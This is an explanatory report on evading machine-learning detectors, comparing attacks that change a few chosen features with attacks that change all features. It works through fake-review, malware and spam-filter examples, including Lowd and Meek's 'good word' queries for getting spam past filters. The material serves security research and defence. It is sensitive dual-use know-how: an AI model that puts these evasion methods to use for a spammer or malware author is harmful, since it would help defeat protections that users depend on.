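# Selective and uniform feature perturbation: when changing a few chosen inputs defeats a detector more easily than changing all of them

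## What selective and uniform perturbation mean

Selective and uniform feature perturbation are two ways of altering an input so that a trained detector misclassifies it. A detector, such as a spam filter, a malware scanner or a program that looks for computer-generated pictures, is a classifier that labels an input as harmless or as malicious, fraudulent or fake. It uses measured properties of the input, called features. A selective perturbation alters only a few features, chosen for their effect on the detector, while a uniform perturbation alters every feature by a similar amount.

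People often claim that selective perturbation does more damage than uniform perturbation for the same effort. Whether this is true depends on how they measure effort and whether the attacks they compare differ only in the number of features changed. Often the attacks differ in other ways too.

### A detector and its score

A detector consists of a threshold and a function that maps a feature vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ) to a single number, the score. It flags an input if the score reaches the threshold and lets it pass otherwise.

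Take an invented detector for fake product reviews, with four features on a scale from 0 to 10. Let x₁ stand for the number of reviews the account posted that day, x₂ for the amount of text in capitals, x₃ for the resemblance to other reviews, and x₄ for the age of the account. The score is

s(x) = 0.6x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.2x₃ − 0.1x₄

and the threshold is 5. The last weight is negative because an old account looks more trustworthy than a new one. A fake review with the features (7, 5, 8, 2) scores 4.2 + 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.2 = 6.1, so the detector flags it, and whoever wrote it has to bring the score down by more than 1.1 to get it through. Many real detectors are neural networks or collections of decision trees, where the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, but the same vocabulary applies to them.

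### Evasion

Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that a trained detector gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), places evasion at the deployment stage, when training is over and the attacker can alter only the model's inputs. Poisoning attacks interfere with the training itself. In evasion, the attacker tries to produce adversarial examples, which the taxonomy describes as inputs that can be moved into any class the attacker chooses, often with a very small change. The March 2025 edition is the latest final version. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026, focused on attacks against agentic systems (software that takes actions on its own) and open for comment until 18 December.

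The 2025 definition of evasion does not depend on how many features change. It covers both an attacker who rewrites one field of a record and one who slightly changes every pixel of a photograph.

### Two meanings of "targeted"

In most of the literature, "targeted" describes the label the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues call an evasion attack targeted if the attacker chooses the class that the model should assign to the altered input, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. An attack meant to make a classifier label a picture of a cat "toaster" is targeted in this sense, even if it alters every pixel.

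In the other sense, an attack is "targeted" because it changes particular input features. This is selective perturbation, and it need not involve the choice of label. Some papers, including work on Ethereum fraud detectors, use the word in both senses at once. The NIST taxonomy adds another sense for poisoning attacks, which it calls targeted when they are aimed at a few particular samples.

The meaning of "targeted" is easier to confuse with detectors than with image classifiers. For each input, a classifier with a thousand labels has 999 wrong ones, so it matters whether an attacker wants a specific one. A detector has only two labels, so the only wrong label for a malicious input is "harmless". The standard distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks then disappears, and people can more easily use "targeted" to mean something else. In this report, "class-targeted" means aimed at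 a particular label, and "selective" means limited to chosen features.

### Measuring the size of a change

Any comparison of attacks needs a budget, a limit on how much the attacker may change. Researchers usually state it as a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. Suppose the fake reviewer lowers x₁ by 3 and x₃ by 4, so that the vector of changes is (−3, 0, −4, 0). Four norms give four different sizes:

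- The L0 norm is the number of changed features, here 2. (Strictly it is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same.)
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes: 3 + 4 = 7.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length: √(9 + 16) = 5.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, 4.

An L-infinity limit caps the largest change to any single feature, so an attacker can change every feature by that amount without using more of the limit than changing one would. An L0 limit caps how many features change, but the attacker can move each of those as far as its range allows. The first therefore favours uniform attacks and the second selective ones, so changing the norm can reverse the ranking of two attacks.

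The claim that selective perturbation beats uniform perturbation has no definite meaning unless we specify the limit on the attacker's changes. In the review detector example, under an L-infinity limit of 1.5, an attacker who changes only x₁ lowers the score from 6.1 to 5.2, and the detector still flags the review. If he moves all four features by 1.5, each in the direction that helps him, the score falls to 4.6 and the review passes. Under an L1 limit of 2, the selective attack works better. Changing only x₁ by 2 lowers the score to 4.9, which is enough to pass, while changing each feature by 0.5 lowers it only to 5.6.

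Published attacks use different norms. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the Carlini–Wagner attack, a well-known optimisation method, can use L0, L2 or L-infinity, while projected gradient descent, which improves the altered input step by step and pulls it back inside the limit each time, applies to L2 and L-infinity. Some defences are also designed around a particular norm. Randomized smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of an input and returns the most likely answer, gives a provable guarantee against changes up to a certain L2 length. Changing one feature is the smallest possible change in L0, but it can still far exceed that L2 limit.

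### Three choices inside one comparison

The phrase "selective against uniform" tends to combine three separate decisions an attacker makes. The first is whether to change a few features or all of them. If he changes only a few, the second is whether to choose them for their effect or at random. The third is whether to push each feature in the direction that helps him (a directed perturbation) or in a random direction (random noise).

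An attack that changes every feature doesn't involve choosing which ones to change, so the three decisions give six kinds of attack. The table shows each kind applied to the fake review with an L2 budget of exactly 2. An attack on one feature can move it by 2, and an attack on all four can move each by 1.

| Features changed | Direction | Average change in score | How often the review passes |
|---|---|---|---|
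| One, chosen (x₁) | Directed | −1.2 | Always |
| One, chosen (x₁) | Random | 0 | 1 time in 2 |
| One, drawn by lot | Directed | −0.5 | 1 time in 4 |
| One, drawn by lot | Random | 0 | 1 time in 8 |
| All four | Directed | −1.0 | Never |
| All four | Random | 0 | Never |

The claim that "a sparse attack beats uniform noise" is usually based on comparing the top row with the bottom one, and those two attacks differ in all three respects. Their scores differ by 1.2 points. An attacker who starts from noise on all four features and corrects only the signs gains 1.0 of those points, and concentrating the budget on x₁ adds the remaining 0.2. Most of the selective attack's apparent advantage therefore comes from knowing which way to push the features.

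Changing fewer features doesn't help by itself here, either. A directed change to one feature chosen at random lowers the score by 0.5 on average, half as much as the directed change to all four. Changing a single feature works better than changing all four only when that feature is x₁, which has a large weight. These proportions come from the invented weights and would differ for a detector with other weights.

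A fair test uses the same detector, the same inputs and the same perturbation budget, measured in the same norm, and varies one decision at a time. Comparing a directed attack on chosen features with a directed attack on all features shows whether concentrating the perturbation on a few features helps. Whether the choice of features matters can be tested by comparing the chosen features with an equal number selected at random, with the direction of change set the same way for both. Random noise is a sensible baseline for a separate question, which is how well a detector copes with accidental disturbance such as measurement error or image compression.

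Both attacks must also be allowed the same number of attempts. In the fourth row, a single random change to a random feature gets the review through 1 time in 8. An attacker who can submit ten independent versions and needs only one to pass succeeds about 74 per cent of the time. Retrying in this way is a search for a version that the detector misses, so a paper that allows retries for only one attack is comparing an attack that searches with one that doesn't.

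### What the attacker knows

A selective attack depends on access, because the attacker needs some knowledge of how features affect the detector to choose which ones to change. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study the case because it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and see the results.

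The attacker's task depends on what the detector returns. In a score-based attack, he sees the model's confidence scores. With the review detector, five queries would reveal every weight, one for the original review and one for each of the four features. In a decision-based attack, he sees only "flagged" or "passed" and has to search for the boundary between them by trial and error. This takes more queries, although Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

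Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. In one variety that matters particularly for detectors, the attacker does not have the model but knows which features it uses and has data similar to the training set. According to the NIST taxonomy, this assumption is important in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where a separate step extracts features before training. Such an attacker can train a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and try that attack on the real detector. A selective attack would probably transfer only where both models rely on the same few features.

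### Success rates and detection rates

Papers mainly report the outcome as an attack success rate or a detection rate. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs that the detector still catches. It should be reported with the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the detector wrongly flags, because lowering the detector's threshold can raise both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the full trade-off between these two rates.

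Suppose the review detector is given 1,000 fake reviews and catches 950 of them, at a threshold where it also flags 1 per cent of genuine reviews. An attack then gets 380 of those 950 past the detector. The attack success rate is 380 out of 950, or 40 per cent, and the detection rate falls from 95 to 57 per cent. Including the 50 fakes that the detector missed before the attack would give a success rate of 430 out of 1,000, or 43 per cent, so researchers need to state the denominator.

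Success rates can also exaggerate a small difference. In the table, the directed change to x₁ always passes and the directed change to all four features never does, although their scores are close, at 4.9 and 5.1. Both attacks would fail with a threshold of 4.8 and work with a threshold of 5.2. Comparing attacks at several budgets or false-positive rates gives a much better idea of how far apart they are.

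### Features and the objects behind them

So far the attacker has directly edited the numbers that the detector takes as input. The space of these numbers is called feature space. A real attacker has to change the web page, program or traffic flow that produces the numbers, and researchers call the set of such objects problem space.

A change that is small in the L2 norm can still be difficult for our fake reviewer to make, or bad for his business. He cannot immediately make his account older; he has to wait or get hold of an older one. If he rewrites the text to look less like other reviews, the amount of capitals may change too. He can easily carry out the attack on x₁ by posting fewer reviews, but posting many may be the whole point of his business.

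For photographs the gap is narrow, because the features are pixel values and an attacker can alter nearly any of them slightly. Security data allow fewer changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe two projects, one on malicious domains and network traffic and the other on network intrusion and phishing. Both found that attacks designed for continuous data such as images produced infeasible examples when applied to security data, meaning that the altered feature vectors matched nothing that could exist. Vassilev and colleagues also cite Pierazzi and colleagues, who formalised evasion in problem space and built feasible adversarial examples for Android malware.

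Attackers may work differently in practice. The NIST taxonomy describes a case from Apruzzese and colleagues in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. A mask can change one small part of an image, while a blur may change all of it.

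## Why concentrating a change can pay

Most detectors rely on some features much more than on others. An attacker can therefore have more effect by putting the whole perturbation budget into the features that matter most, if the budget allows this. For a detector with a linear score, such as the one for fake reviews, the exact difference can be calculated with a little algebra.

### The best attack under each budget

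Write the score as w·x, short for w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. When the attacker adds a vector of changes e to the input, the score becomes w·x + w·e. It moves by w·e wherever the input started, so he has to make w·e as negative as his budget allows. The best way to do this depends on the norm:

- Under an L-infinity limit of ε, he moves every feature by ε in the direction that lowers the score, which falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.
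- Under an L2 limit of ε, the best change is proportional to the weights, so heavy features move a lot and light ones a little. The score falls by ε times the Euclidean length of w.
- Under an L1 limit of ε, each unit he spends on a feature lowers the score by the size of that feature's weight. He does best to spend everything on the largest weight, and the score falls by ε times that weight.
- Under an L0 limit of k features, he multiplies each weight by the distance the feature can still travel in the useful direction, and changes the k features with the largest products.

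*Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) derives the L-infinity result from Hölder's inequality, which implies that the size of w·e cannot exceed the largest single change times the sum of the absolute weights. Moving every feature by exactly ε with the right signs reaches that limit, so no other attack within the budget does better.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) expresses the same results as distances. The smallest change that brings an input to the decision boundary equals the gap between its score and the threshold, divided by a norm of the weights. That norm is the sum of the absolute weights for an L-infinity budget, the length of the weight vector for L2, and the largest absolute weight for L1. The fake review had a gap of 1.1, so the reviewer needs to move all four features by slightly more than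 1.1 each, make a change of L2 length 1.70, or move x₁ alone by 1.83.

Under an L2 budget, changing features in proportion to their weights lowers the score more than changing only one feature or changing all of them equally. With a budget of 2, proportional changes lower the review's score by 1.30, compared with 1.2 for changing x₁ alone and 1.0 for changing all four features equally.

The effect of the number of useful features also depends on which norm limits the attacker's changes. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) analyzes a model where s features have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0. The squared error that an attacker can add grows with s² under an L-infinity limit and with s under an L2 limit. It doesn't grow with s under an L1 limit, because putting the whole change into one of the s features adds as much error as spreading it across all of them.

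### A detector with a hundred features

Suppose a detector has 100 features, five with weight 2 and 95 with weight 0.1. The attacker has to lower the score by 5 using changes whose sizes add up to at most 10 (an L1 budget).

Suppose the attacker moves every feature by 0.1 and picks each direction by coin toss. The average effect on the score is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(5 × 2² + 95 × 0.1²), or 0.46. Even if all 100 directions happen to be right, the score falls by only 0.1 × 19.5 = 1.95, and he needs it to fall by 5. If he moves only the five features with weight 2, by 2 each in the right direction, the score falls by 20, four times what he needs.

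The heavy-five attack is about 44 times as strong as typical random noise. Getting the signs right increases the strength by a factor of 4.3, from 0.46 to 1.95, and choosing the heavy features increases it by a further factor of 10.3, from 1.95 to 20.

Changing fewer features does not in itself increase the average fall in the score. If the attacker picks five features at random and pushes each by 2 in the right direction, their average weight is 0.195 and the score falls by an average of 5 × 2 × 0.195 = 1.95, the same as for the directed change to all 100. The results vary more, though. About 77 per cent of draws contain no heavy feature and lower the score by 1, while about 21 per cent contain one and lower it by 4.8, slightly less than the attacker needs. The remaining 2 per cent succeed.

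If all 100 features had a weight of 0.195, any directed change adding up to 10 would lower the score by 1.95, whether it fell on one feature or on all of them. Concentrating a change helps only when it falls on features with larger weights than the rest, so here it would gain nothing.

An L1 limit also helps the selective attack. A change of 0.1 to every feature has an L1 norm of 10, an L2 norm of 1 and an L-infinity norm of 0.1, so it exactly reaches a limit set at any of these values. The table shows how far the score falls under each limit.

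| Limit on the change | All 100 features equally | The five heavy features equally | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of 10 | 1.95 | 20 | 20 |
| L2 norm of 1 | 1.95 | 4.47 | 4.58 |
| L-infinity norm of 0.1 | 1.95 | 1.0 | 1.95 |

Concentrating the change multiplies its effect by ten under the first limit and by a little over two under the second. Under the third, it roughly halves the effect, so the dense attack works better.

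Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, measure how evenly a classifier spreads its weights. They divide the sum of the absolute weights by the number of features times the largest absolute weight. The result is 1 if all the weights are equal in size and 1/n if only one of n features has a nonzero weight. The detector above scores 0.0975, and its inverse, 10.3, is the gain from concentrating a change under an L1 budget. A defender can reduce this gain by making the weights more even.

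Whether evenly spread weights are the safest choice depends on the attack. According to *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018), a linear classifier resists L-infinity attacks better if most of its weights are zero, while dense weights can be nearly optimal against L2 attacks.

How uneven the weights are also depends on which features the designer uses to describe the input. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) includes a proof that a random rotation of the coordinates spreads any fixed vector almost evenly across them. Each new feature would then be a mixture of all the old ones, and the detector would make the same decisions without weighting any feature much more than the rest. Selective attacks probably gain most where each feature is a separate thing that someone can change, like a field in a record.

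### Many small changes in a deep network

A neural network has no fixed weight for each input, so the gradient of its score takes the place of w. The gradient lists the slope of the score in each feature, and for small enough changes to the input, the score moves approximately in line with those slopes.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains that changes too small to see can fool an image classifier because their effects add up across pixels. If n pixels each move by ε in the right direction and the average size of a weight is m, the score moves by εmn. The total effect grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. The paper's fast gradient sign method produces a directed, uniform perturbation rather than a selective one. It computes the gradient of the model's error once and moves every pixel by ε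 in the direction that increases the error.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The method shifts each pixel up or down by ε, set here to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear model that misclassified 1.6 per cent of unaltered 3s and 7s misclassified 99 per cent of the altered ones. For that model, the method is the best possible L-infinity attack, meaning an attack that limits how much any single pixel can change. A maxout network, a neural network built from piecewise-linear units, misclassified 89.4 per cent of altered digits.

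Goodfellow and colleagues found that training a network on random sign changes protected it much less than training it on directed ones. A maxout network trained on both clean and attacked digits had its error rate under the same attack fall to 17.9 per cent. When they instead added a random +ε or −ε to each pixel during training, the rate was still 86.2 per cent. Noise with a mean of zero has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed weight vector, so the random training examples rarely contained the kind of change that fools the network.

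*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) rules out a literal version of the linear explanation. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and under that version an image and its altered copy should lie on the same piece. The line between them crossed many pieces, and the gradient-sign direction crossed more than a random direction did. But the attack only requires most of the gradient's signs to stay correct along the line, and the error rates suggest that they do. The linear approximation is less reliable when an attacker changes a few pixels by a large amount.

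### How much larger random noise has to be

In the 100-feature example, the best change of L2 length 1 lowers the score by 4.58, while a random-sign change of the same length typically moves it by 0.46, one tenth as much. In d dimensions, a random direction has on average 1/d of its squared length along w, so its component along w is typically about 1/√d of its length. Random noise therefore has to be about √d times as long as the best attack to move the score as much, or ten times as long when d = 100.

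Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this for linear classifiers and extended it to nonlinear ones whose decision boundaries curve only a little. For the photographs in one of their examples, √d was about 400.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied an intermediate case, in which a subspace of m dimensions is chosen at random and the attacker finds the best change inside it. That change must be about √(d/m) times as long as in the worst case. If m is 1 per cent of d, it is only ten times as long and may still be too small to see in a photograph. They checked the formula on four networks with 1,000 samples each, using subspaces down to a hundredth of the full dimension. The changes needed were on average 0 to 10 per cent longer than predicted.

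The ratio depends on how often the noise must cause an error. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier with 2,500 features withstood random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial change. This bound is lower than 50, the square root of 2,500, because the calculation tolerated an error rate of only 1 per cent.

Franceschi and colleagues generalised the result to other norms, where the ratio also depends on the weights. Ignoring constants, their formula gives a ratio of about 44 for the 100-feature detector under L1, 10 under L2 and 4.3 under L-infinity. The L1 and L-infinity values match the factors in the worked example. If a detector uses only one feature, the L-infinity ratio drops to about 1, because noise in the other features has no effect. The researchers tested their predictions on VGG-19, an image classifier,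 with 200 photographs, and the results matched closely across norms.

Robustness to noise can also be easy to achieve. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a linear regression model in which the gap between ordinary performance and performance under random changes vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, but the gap for adversarial changes does not. Almost any competent attack on a detector with many features will therefore look effective compared with random noise, whether it changes five features or all of them.

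The formula for random subspaces doesn't apply directly to randomly chosen features, because a random direction mixes all the features and so nearly always includes a little of the heavy ones. In the 100-feature example, a random five-dimensional subspace typically contains a change with about 22 per cent of the best possible effect. Five randomly chosen features usually include no heavy one, and changing them then achieves at most about 5 per cent of the best possible effect.

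Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the nearest boundary point to each of 100 images, then the nearest in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly, so an attacker can choose among many directions that are nearly as good as the best. The team also found notably more curvature in the subspaces spanned by these directions than in random ones. Fawzi and colleagues had supported their assumption of a flat boundary with pictures of it along random directions, so flatness may describe the boundary better in the directions of random noise than in those an attacker would use.

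The choice of directions matters. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a way to calculate a small subspace of harmful directions from a network's parameters. Removing the part of each attack that lay in this subspace cut the success rate from 28.01 to 9.20 per cent, while removing a random subspace of the same size cut it only to 25.42 per cent. Each direction may involve every pixel, so the result isn't evidence that changing only a few pixels is more effective.

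### Ranges and costs

So far, every unit of change has used the same amount of the attacker's budget, and features have had plenty of room to move. An attacker on a real system has to consider leverage, which is how far the score moves for each unit of budget used on a feature. For a linear score, leverage is the weight divided by the budget needed to move the feature by one unit. If the attacker can change features gradually, and each further unit of change to a feature uses the same amount of budget, the best plan is to change the feature with the highest leverage until it reaches the end of its range, then move on to the next highest.

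If features have narrow ranges, even this plan may have to change many of them. Suppose no feature in the 100-feature example can move by more than 0.3. Moving the five heavy features by 0.3 each lowers the score by 3 and uses only 1.5 of the budget of 10. Using the remaining 8.5 on 29 light features lowers the score by another 0.85. The best attack now changes 34 features and lowers the score by 3.85, which is still short of 5.

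Choosing gets harder when changes are all or nothing. Imagine that the fake reviewer has ten hours to lower his score by more than 1.1. One edit takes six hours and lowers it by 0.9, and two others each take five hours and lower it by 0.6. The six-hour edit has the highest leverage, but if he starts with it, he has no time for another and lowers his score by only 0.9. The other two edits together lower it by 1.2, so the review passes. This is the knapsack problem, which involves picking the most valuable set of items that fits a fixed capacity. It is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

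If all features are equally easy to change and the effects add up, the attacker can rank the features by effect and take the top k. But *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) points out that finding the fewest pixels that will fool a classifier is NP-hard in general. All pixels are equally easy to change in that problem, so the difficulty comes from how the pixels interact.

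### When greedy choice works

The usual shortcut is a greedy search, in which the attacker tries each available change, keeps the one that helps most, and repeats. This can fail badly when features interact. Suppose a detector's score is the larger of x₁ and x₃, and both are 8. Lowering only one leaves the score at 8, so a greedy attacker finds no first change that helps, even though lowering both to 0 would bring the score to 0.

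Greedy choice comes with a performance guarantee if the attack's objective is submodular, meaning that a change never helps more after other changes than it would have before them. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) sets out the standard results. If extra changes never lower the objective, greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value. If they can lower it, the guarantee for submodular functions is one third of the best possible value.

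In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved that the attack objective is submodular for some neural text classifiers under simplifying assumptions. The resulting guarantee applies only to the objective, so an attacker who achieves 63 per cent of the best possible change in it may still fail to change the label.

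Outside such cases the guarantee weakens or disappears. The *AdvCat* paper (2022), which presents a method for testing security classifiers, shows that the attacker's problem is weakly submodular if the classifier is smooth enough, which gives a looser guarantee. The *Parsimonious* paper includes a counterexample showing that its image-attack objective isn't submodular. Greedy choice still came close to projected gradient descent there, and a local search that could also undo earlier choices did slightly better.

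### Searching among categories

Many security features are categories with no natural order, such as the type of event in a log. An attacker can replace one value with another but cannot change a value slightly, so these features have no equivalent of a small uniform perturbation.

Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, treat evasion as a knapsack problem with a limit on the number of changed features. The greedy method they compare against tests each new candidate together with every subset of the features already changed, so the number of tests roughly doubles with each feature added. Their own method, FEAT, ranks the features by their gradients for the input at hand and keeps a shortlist. It then searches the shortlist as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides his plays between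 slot machines that have paid well and ones he has hardly tried. Each feature is a machine, and the reward is how far changing it moves the classifier towards a wrong label. FEAT picks the feature with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus for uncertainty, and after a few rounds it ranks the features again.

Bao and colleagues also ran a version called FEAT-B, which draws its shortlist at random. The table compares the two versions on four datasets, with success rates first and then the average number of queries per successful attack.

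| Dataset | Most features changed | Success, ranked shortlist | Success, random shortlist | Queries, ranked | Queries, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 6 | 97% | 90% | 887 | 2,057 |
| Network attack reports | 5 | 92% | 74% | 111 | 2,500 |
| Windows malware | 14 | 91% | 87% | 5,923 | 9,959 |
| Health records | 6 | 94% | 94% | 20 | 7,108 |

Compared with FEAT-B's random shortlist, FEAT's ranking raised the success rate on three of the four datasets and reduced the number of queries on all four. The comparison probably understates the value of selection, because FEAT-B still searches for the best features within its shortlist. But it also favors FEAT, whose ranking requires the model's gradients, while FEAT-B needs only the model's scores. The ranking can't be used on detectors built from decision trees, because they have no gradients.

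A gradient ranking is not enough. On the network attack reports, a method that used gradients without testing how changes combine succeeded only 59 per cent of the time. The full greedy search succeeded 80 per cent of the time, still well below FEAT, and took about 37,000 queries. Bao and colleagues prove a limit on how much their search can lose compared with always picking the best feature, but the rewards can change as the input is modified. They have only experimental evidence that the rewards stay stable enough between rankings.

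### Importance and leverage

Analysts often rank a model's features by global importance, a measure of how much the model relies on each one across a whole dataset. Changing a high-ranking feature can still fail to help an attacker on a particular input, even though the top of the ranking is an obvious place to look for targets.

A feature with a large weight doesn't help an attacker if he can't change its value, or can change it only in the wrong direction. Demontis and colleagues tested detectors of malicious PDF files that count 114 keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a file, but removing them may break it. A keyword that strongly suggests malware has a large weight, but it is useless to him because he would need to lower its count. In their tests, one classifier withstood the attack better than a standard one, although its weights were less evenly distributed. They explained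 that their measure of evenness allows for changes in both directions, while this attacker could only add keywords.

Interactions can have the same effect. If the score is the larger of x₁ and x₃, both features may rank high across thousands of reviews, but in a review with x₁ at 3 and x₃ at 8, lowering x₁ does not change the score. Even in a linear model, a weight's size depends on the feature's units. Recording an account's age in years instead of days multiplies its weight by 365 but does not make the age any easier to change.

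An attacker can avoid these mistakes by measuring leverage on the input he wants to change. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) describes a method that masks one feature of an input at a time, records how the model's output changes, and looks for replacement values for the features with the largest effect. These measurements can go out of date during an attack. Once the reviewer has lowered x₃ from 8 to 2, the score is 3 and x₁ is the only feature worth lowering.

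## Spam filters: chosen words against random words

Early statistical spam filters were linear detectors with a weight for each word. A spammer could lower a message's score by adding words that appear mostly in legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much the choice of words mattered.

### How the filters add up words

A naive Bayes filter estimates how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and treats the words as independent. A word's weight is the natural logarithm of its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. Suppose "refinance" appears in 2 per cent of spam and 0.1 per cent of legitimate messages, while "meeting" appears in 1 per cent of spam and 4 per cent of legitimate messages. Their weights are ln 20 ≈ 3.0 and ln 0.25 ≈ −1.4. A spammer would need three words like "meeting" to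 cancel one "refinance".

A maximum-entropy filter, better known today as logistic regression, also adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold. Training sets all the weights together, at the values that best predict the labels of the training messages.

These filters record only whether each word appears in a message, so adding thirty new words changes thirty features by one unit each, and the L0 and L1 norms of the change are both 30. Experiments on these filters therefore can't compare a few large changes with many small ones, but they can show how much the choice of words matters.

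### Good words and random words

Lowd and Meek trained both filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 later ones. They set the thresholds so that each filter wrongly blocked 10 per cent of legitimate mail. They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 would therefore get half of the blocked spam through.

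The table shows how many words that would take. Lowd and Meek estimated these numbers from the average weight of the words in each list. The ranges cover four collections of ordinary English that a spammer could use without access to other people's mail: Reuters news, written British English, spoken British English, and posts from Usenet, an early discussion network.

| Words added | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
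|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Never enough | Never enough |
| The most common English words | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| Any good words, found by querying the filter | 59 (3,083 queries) | 20 (4,262 queries) |
| The best words, found by querying the filter | 29 (61,982 queries) | 9 (68,987 queries) |

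Random words made a message look more like spam. They had a slightly positive weight on average, and about 132 of them would have raised the naive Bayes score by 1. Lowd and Meek, following John Graham-Cumming, attribute this to spammers having already stuffed their messages with random words, which taught the filters to associate such words with spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) lists common words as ineffective against naive Bayes too. To succeed with them, a spammer would need to add about a thousand words to each message.

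Comparing word frequencies worked far better, although the best text collection for one filter was the worst for the other. With a list drawn from Reuters news, an attacker needed only 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy. With a list drawn from Usenet posts, the attacker needed 257 and 149 words, respectively.

### What querying adds

An attacker who can send test messages can find out which words help spam pass the filter instead of guessing. In Lowd and Meek's method, he first finds a message that the filter only just blocks, then adds one dictionary word at a time and notes which words get it through. A longer version of the search compares these good words with spammy ones to find the good words that carry the most weight in the filter.

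Comparing the two searches helps separate the effect of a word's direction from the effect of its size. Random words often raise the spam score. The shorter search mainly corrects the direction, because it accepts any word that lowers the score enough to get a borderline message through. Choosing the words that lower the score most then cuts the number needed by about half, from 59 to 29 for naive Bayes and from 20 to 9 for maximum entropy. As in the 100-feature example, part of the best words' advantage over random ones comes from having the right sign.

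The difference between the filters also fits the linear arithmetic. Their average negative weights were almost the same, at −0.024 for naive Bayes and −0.023 for maximum entropy. But the most negative weight was −0.13 for naive Bayes and −0.63 for maximum entropy, so a single word could cover 63 per cent of the gap for the median message in the maximum-entropy filter. That filter missed 31 per cent less spam in ordinary mail but was easier to defeat with well-chosen words. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60 to 100 per cent more words. Weight capping, later tried on Android malware detectors, is a related method.

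Whether the longer search is worthwhile depends on how many messages the spammer could get past the filter. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries would be reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

### Retraining

Lowd and Meek also ran the attack on real messages. They added words at random from a list of 1,000 good ones until a message passed, and gave up after 100 words. A list of any good words got 62.5 per cent of the spam that naive Bayes had blocked through, and a list of the best words got 87.2 per cent through. Both lists got more than 99 per cent past the maximum entropy filter.

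They then retrained the filters with altered spam from half of the test messages and attacked the other half with the same lists. The attack had almost no effect. The retrained filters blocked between 0.15 per cent less and 1.4 per cent more spam than the original filters blocked before any attack.

This is good evidence that retraining can make a known word list useless, but the attacker in the experiment never searched for a new list. Lowd and Meek assumed, and hoped, that a filter could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

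*An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes another way to choose the words, called a "magic word" attack. The attack uses projected gradient descent to find changes to the feature vector that would help spam get past the filter, then looks for words that would produce those changes. It worked on traditional machine-learning filters even when the attacker knew little or nothing about the target.

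### Ranking words by deletion

In a modern text classifier, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so many attacks measure that effect directly. They delete one word, record how far the classifier's confidence falls, put the word back and move on to the next. If a filter's confidence that a message is spam falls from 92 per cent to 61 per cent without the word "prize", that word scores 0.31. The attacker then changes the highest-scoring word first.

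In a linear filter, deleting a word lowers the total by exactly its weight, so the method ranks the words correctly by weight. In other classifiers it can fail in the same way as greedy search. If either "prize" or "winner" is enough for the filter to flag the message, deleting only one of them changes nothing.

The ranking also takes one query per word before the attack changes anything, so long texts require many queries, as *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) notes. Following the order strictly can also change more words than necessary. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) instead keeps several partly altered texts at once and compares the results of changing each one further.

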